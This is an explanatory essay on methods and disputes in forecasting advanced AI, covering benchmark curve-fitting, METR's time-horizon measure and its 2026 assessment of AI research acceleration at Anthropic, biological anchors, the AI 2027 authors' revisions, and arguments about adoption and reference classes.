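A percentage can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so a benchmark score can't follow a straight line for long. A more sensible choice is the logistic curve, which starts slowly, is steepest at 50% and flattens near the top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. On this curve the odds, score / (1 − score), grow by the same factor every year.

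Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. The odds go from 2/98 to 4/96, so they grow by a factor of 2.04. The same growth in odds would raise a score from 10% to 18.5%, or from 50% to 67%. The table extends the first two scores in both ways.

| Year | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 7 | 16% | 75% |
| 9 | 20% | 93% |

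A forecaster who draws a straight line through the low scores predicts far too little progress, while one who waits until year 5 and extends the steep part of the curve predicts too much, and soon predicts scores above 100%.

Forecasts from a logistic curve are sensitive to errors in the early scores. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is two more correct answers, which could easily be luck, but an error that small shifts the predicted dates of later scores by years. Forecasters also have to set the curve's floor and ceiling correctly. Guessing scores 25% on a test with four choices per question, and if 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will score about 95%.

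Curves stop being useful for forecasting once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score near its ceiling. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters can't predict scores on the tests that will challenge future models, because nobody has written those tests yet.

### METR's time horizon

METR compares easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and reported a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models. This means the model was estimated to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person around 50 minutes. The model may need much less time than a person, or more.

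METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the calculation. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. It pays people to do many of them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

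chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the collection. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

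If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 1.2 hours. People who read that a model "can do 12-hour tasks" may not realise that it fails half of them, or that an employer who needs it to succeed 80% of the time would have to give it tasks a tenth as long.

Fitting a curve to a model's results can give odd estimates of its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but it failed a few very short tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its record had improved. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of them. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

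The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest times on the list are likely to be overestimates due to chance. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

These errors matter less for the trend, because many of them affect old and new models alike. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the calculation uses the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could change by more than a factor of two. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

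Steady doubling in the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take people, may also not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which makes the progress of those years look less impressive. The easy stretch can't explain the growth since then, from about 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

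### Past 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. None of its 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours, and few came close. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR could not put a tight upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% range for the model's 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for the next record holder, a preview of Claude Mythos, was "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks.

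People extend the trend anyway. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates put the doubling time near four months.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date, counting from spring 2026 |
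|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | around the start of 2028 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | second half of 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.7 years | early 2030 |

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that the starting figure is right. An error in the starting figure matters less, because if the true horizon was 8 hours or 32, the date moves by only one doubling time. The calculation also assumes that a 50% success rate is enough and that METR could still test tasks that take a person a year. At $100 an hour, one person's attempt at such a task would cost $200,000, and METR would need many attempts.

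The pace could change in either direction. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the budget does. However, AI may be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that scores on the company's index of AI ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

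One extrapolation has already proved too slow. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to forecast the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated the tests, but even the bottom of the widest range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

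In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a harder set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

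### Do the horizons carry over to real work?

Nathan Witkin thinks METR's graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. In *Against the METR graph* he objects that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative, and that the tasks were artificial. METR itself had listed many of the ways its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task automatically, mistakes carry a penalty in only a few, and none involves working with anyone else.

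OpenAI has since published success rates for its agents on real research tasks inside the company (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. By October, METR's measure had been above 12 hours for months, so similar systems were doing much worse on real work than on METR's tasks.

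The growth is harder to judge. If we take the middle of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and apply METR's formula, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend. But the same calculation shows hardly any growth in the 80% horizon, from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, because two points are very little to fit a curve to and both 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.

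People can read the same company's results so differently partly because they look at different success rates. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work are far below what METR's chart implies and that the gap is widening. He relies on the horizon at 80% success, which grew much more slowly for OpenAI's systems from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. That figure matters to people who need dependable work, but a system that succeeds half the time may still serve people who can easily check the result and try again.

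### Biological anchors

To predict from a trend when an ability will arrive, a forecaster needs to know where on the trend it lies. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to work this out from biology for transformative AI, meaning AI that would bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much.

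Cotra used six estimates of the compute, which she called anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does during childhood and youth. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10²⁴ in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The highest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. For three of the others, she assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and used scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. These three differed in how long the network would have to act before receiving feedback on its performance, from seconds to years. She gave them 65% of the weight, the lifetime anchor 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, and reserved 10% for the chance that all six were too low.

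The rest of the calculation combines three trends. Spending on the largest training run rises, each dollar buys more operations, and better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. Suppose, in round numbers, that training the system would take 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods, and that by 2045 better algorithms have cut this a thousandfold, to 10³¹. If a company can then spend $100 billion and each dollar buys 10²⁰ operations, it can buy the 10³¹ operations it needs, so the forecast date is 2045. Cotra repeated this for the whole range of requirements and got a median date of about 2050.

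The weakest assumption is that the compute used by brains or by evolution indicates how much a machine needs. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that engineers reach the same result as nature by such different means that the compute nature used is hardly relevant. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, replied that the anchors were meant to put rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. The highest anchor was 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the bounds were very wide.

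Cotra's median date is too far off to score, but some of her inputs can already be checked. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI put the cost of xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs that year, at roughly half of that, which is close for a five-year forecast given how fast training costs had been growing. She was much too cautious about algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, whereas an Epoch AI study of language models from 2012 to 2023 estimated about eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 5, and halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of 512. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040, partly because she had come to think that a less capable system could be enough if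 it automated AI research.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, bases its forecast on measurements of AI instead of biology. Its model predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It projects how many researchers and how much computing power the leading company will have, and uses these to project how quickly its algorithms will improve. As effective compute rises, AI programmers get better and speed up the research, which raises effective compute further. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. After that, the model estimates how quickly AI could take over the rest of AI research.

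The forecast depends on the level of ability required, which the forecasters at first set by deciding how long a METR time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because of these two changes and new results from METR (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

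They also had to decide whether the doublings would get faster. An 80% horizon of one hour must double about eleven times to reach 2,000 hours. If each doubling takes four months, that takes 44 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 27 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The two assumptions give dates almost a year and a half apart, but METR's data are too noisy to distinguish reliably between the assumptions.

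In August Lifland and colleagues called these "huge weaknesses" and conceded that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

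The uplift method replaces one uncertain number with another. The same calculation gives 33 months with an uplift of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in its follow-up trial, and 13 months with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's employees reported. Lifland and colleagues argue that employees' exaggeration doesn't much affect the doubling time as long as the exaggeration isn't getting worse. That is fair, but the programmers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed, so it is hard to be confident that the exaggeration stays constant.

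A third version of the model extrapolates company revenue. All three versions give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But the same three forecasters chose the inputs for every version and already knew roughly what date they expected, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had made each version separately. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent researchers test influential models of this kind by varying the assumptions and comparing the predictions with what happens.

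In METR's study of Anthropic, as reported by The Indian Express, employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two figures cover different periods, since the doubling is an average over the past year and the best model is new. But making each employee much faster may speed up the research far less, because the research also has to wait for experiments to run.

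## Why do informed forecasters disagree about advanced AI?

Current forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years, even among people who follow the field professionally. In spring 2026, the median forecast for AGI from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was 2050. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

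Other forecasts fall in between. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. METR researcher Thomas Kwa used a simple model in February to estimate that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | A system on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel agrees that it does | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
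| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and several other tests, including building a model car from instructions | October 2032 | None |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 | The model's assumptions hold |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 | Nobody deliberately slows development much |

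The best-known sceptics mostly object to relying on large language models and don't give a date. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in September 2026 that these models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has founded a company to pursue a different approach, so his scepticism doesn't extend to AI in general. That same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that large language models are too unreliable, disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

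Marcus has also made a testable prediction. He bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 no AI will be able to do eight of the ten tasks on a list. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If Marcus loses, he will have been wrong about what these models can do, but he could still be right that they aren't AGI.

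### Different milestones

The forecasts differ partly because they define advanced AI differently. The main AI Futures forecast covers one occupation, AI research, while the expert panel's covers every office job. The panel's definition also requires a product that anyone can buy, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, whereas an AI system that does AI research would meet the AI Futures definition even if a company used it only internally.

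But definitions don't explain most of the gap here, because the AI Futures forecasters also give a harder milestone a higher probability by an earlier date. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, at 35 to 65% before 2028. The panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, but the median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of it by 2039.

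The groups disagree about the near future too. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. If that doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours around October 2026. So the experts expected the trend to slow sharply or stop, and a forecaster who thinks it will continue has no reason to accept their later dates.

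Researchers could measure how much definitions matter by asking both groups the same questions. If the AI Futures authors answered the panel's AGI question and the panel forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, any remaining gap would be a disagreement about the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* predicts that a large gap would remain, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

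### When AI does the research

The most important disagreement is over whether AI will speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Better AI helps researchers build still better AI sooner, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 1.6 times as much research as the one before. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes 1.6/2 = 0.8 times as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes 2.7 times as much research, the next one takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

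The dividing line in this example is 2. It is lower if researchers have to wait for experiments, because a company that doubles its AI researchers without buying more chips gets less than twice as much research done. Nobody has measured the real numbers well. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of this question in METR's *Notes*. Economic models can show which quantities matter, but someone still has to measure them inside the companies.

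### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to assess such acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 staff members and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

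METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

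A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic did not simply start increasing its training compute faster. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. A new training method can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

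According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees claimed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought. METR also heard that AI mostly assists human researchers and does little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

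Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR says it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

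ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details would have given other companies a roadmap for going faster. The argument is reasonable, but it would also be convenient for a company with something to hide. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so it had a financial interest in appearing to improve quickly. METR could at least say which of its conclusions depended on redacted material.

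Anthropic's published estimates also showed a speedup, though a smaller one than METR's. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

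Tests that don't use Anthropic's index provide better contrary evidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used Claude Mythos's index score to predict an 80% time horizon of about six hours. METR measured about half that, so the index may have exaggerated Mythos's lead. Naam's point that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks has grown slowly also counts against a general acceleration. METR also found in March that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass a benchmark's tests.

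METR's estimate is good evidence that Anthropic's test scores are rising faster, but weaker evidence about how much of the speedup is due to AI. It can't yet show whether the acceleration will sustain itself. A company that gives all its researchers a useful new tool may work twice as fast from then on without speeding up any further. METR would have to repeat the measurement to tell the difference. If Anthropic is still improving at about twice the old rate in late 2027, the boost will look like a single step. If the rate has reached four or five times the old one, with no faster growth in compute, that would be hard to explain unless better AI was continuing to speed up AI research.

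Forecasters have said they would also change their minds if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed researchers on such projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so convincing evidence of this would remove most of the disagreement. The survey was a small pilot, and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently.

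### How the *AI 2027* authors changed their dates

Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures reacted more strongly to METR's report than most people. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, METR's ratio of 1.9 implies an AI-driven speedup of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. They estimate that this is five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. In August, even the model used by Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

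Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have made at least three large revisions to their forecasts. When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028, and by that November he was saying around 2030. In December the group released a new model that put the automation of coding about three years later than their old one had, mainly because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that in April 2026 he moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030 until METR's report came out, when he moved it to 2027.

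Changing a forecast this often can be reasonable, since a forecaster who never moved would be ignoring the evidence. Moves in both directions are a better sign than a steady drift one way, but a forecaster can also move too far each time. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much movement to expect from someone who weighs evidence correctly. If she starts with probability p, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the answer is known.

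If a forecaster revises her forecasts correctly, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at 30% should add up to 0.21 on average. Suppose she moves from 30% to 60%, then to 20%, and finally to zero when the event doesn't happen. Her squared changes are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.04, which add up to 0.29. A total that high could easily happen by chance on one question, but if her totals were higher than expected on average over many questions, she would be overreacting. Too few of the AI Futures forecasts have come due for anyone to run this test on them.

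The size of the November revision is harder to defend than its direction. If the forecasters trusted their August forecast, they should have doubted METR's measurement. Suppose METR would report a speedup this large 70% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it was real rises only to 0.04 × 0.7 / (0.04 × 0.7 + 0.96 × 0.1), or about 23%. These percentages are invented, but they show that the forecasters must have decided that their August model was badly wrong, or that other evidence already supported METR's measurement. They say they don't yet know why the model failed.

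They still use it for one of their new forecasts, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress as much as METR estimated. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. But fewer than 4% of the original runs reached that speedup, and in those, AI research skill tended to be unusually high already. If METR's figure is too high, this method keeps the wrong runs. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later. Their simpler extrapolations mostly give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's own figures, so an error in those figures would affect many of the dates at once.

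Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, that people should have made these updates months earlier. He asks what they had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. The public evidence included Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Kwa (2026) argued from this in July that AI had more than doubled the output of individual researchers. For example, if research output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double research output.

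But much of this evidence was weak, as careful observers said at the time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself said that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa. When Anthropic published its employees' estimate that Mythos had made them four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the employees had been given and how long they had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) raised similar objections to a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It also warned that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

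Mowshowitz is right that forecasters could have moved partway earlier, since the Opus 5.5 card included a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. But they had good reasons not to move all the way until someone outside the company had examined the data. Mowshowitz thinks some people have now moved too far. His own probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, though "not so far under".

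### The gap between ability and use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators won't accept unreliable systems where mistakes can kill people.

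Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI mainly to electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories saw little gain in productivity for about forty years. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work around it. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

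Their argument is strong against anyone who infers mass unemployment from a benchmark score. It is weaker against the AI Futures forecast, because an AI company can start using a better research system the day it builds one. The company employs experts in using AI and needs no regulator's permission, and its failed experiments rarely kill anyone. If AI first transforms AI research, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms won't delay that step.

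Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can surpass people at most real work by as much as it does at chess. As a test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The prediction has held so far, since the best AI systems have only about matched superforecasters, but it may fail within a few years. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with several of the *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They disagree mainly about whether strong AGI will arrive soon.

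The METR survey suggests that forecasters would still disagree about AI's consequences if they agreed about its abilities. Participants also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of Covid-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such events.

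Statistics on working hours and productivity would help settle this, because they measure use rather than ability. If AI systems could do most office work in 2028 but productivity grew at its usual rate for the next ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about adoption. Rapid productivity growth within two or three years would show that AI spreads differently from electricity.

### Which past cases resemble this one?

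People who take the outside view still have to choose a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread. Someone who compares it to fusion, or to AI itself in the 1960s, will expect it to fall short of its promise. Kokotajlo and his co-authors mostly extrapolate AI's recent progress, which makes the older failures look irrelevant.

The choice matters even if a forecaster uses only the history of AI. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If n attempts have all failed and nothing else is known, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

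m / (n + m + 1)

AI became a research field in 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as one failed attempt to build human-level AI, the chance of success in the next five years is 5/76, or about 7%. But today's huge laboratories do much more research in a year than a dozen people did in the 1950s, so attempts can instead be measured by the amount of research. If total research effort doubles every five years, the next five years will contain as much research as all the years before, and the chance is close to 50%. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made calculations of this kind in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) and also found that the answer depended on what he counted as an attempt.

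No single observation can show which reference class is right, but they lead to different predictions in the meantime. Someone who expects AI to progress like fusion should expect the companies to keep postponing their research milestones, such as OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. Someone who extrapolates recent trends should expect time horizons on real research to keep doubling. Forecasters could record such predictions now and give more weight to the comparison that does better, instead of choosing the one that fits the date they already believe.

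### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts of AI, unlike forecasts of eclipses, can change when the predicted event happens. If investors believe that machines will soon do most office work, they pay for larger data centres, which may bring those machines sooner. Moore's law similarly influenced chipmakers, who for decades planned their research around the pace it predicted because they expected their rivals to keep to it.

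Alarming forecasts can prompt calls to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Dario Amodei had already urged the industry to slow down in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

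The AI Futures forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who agrees with the forecast about the technology but thinks a slowdown is likely could therefore say that such a researcher probably won't arrive that year.

A published forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a pollster can in principle allow for the effect of a published poll on voters. Suppose there would be a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody published a forecast, and that public alarm lowers this chance by half the published figure. A forecast of 60% would lower the chance by 30 percentage points, to 30%, and so would be too high. A forecast of 40% would lower it by 20 points, to 40%, and so would be correct. Simon's proof requires the reaction to change smoothly with the published figure, and nobody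 knows how governments and companies would respond.

Forecasts would be easier to judge if forecasters gave one probability assuming a slowdown and another assuming none, and defined a slowdown in advance. A treaty that limits training compute clearly should count, but a two-week pause at one company should not. If development continues at full speed through 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, the AI Futures forecast will have failed. If governments stop development before one appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or its warning kept the system from being built.
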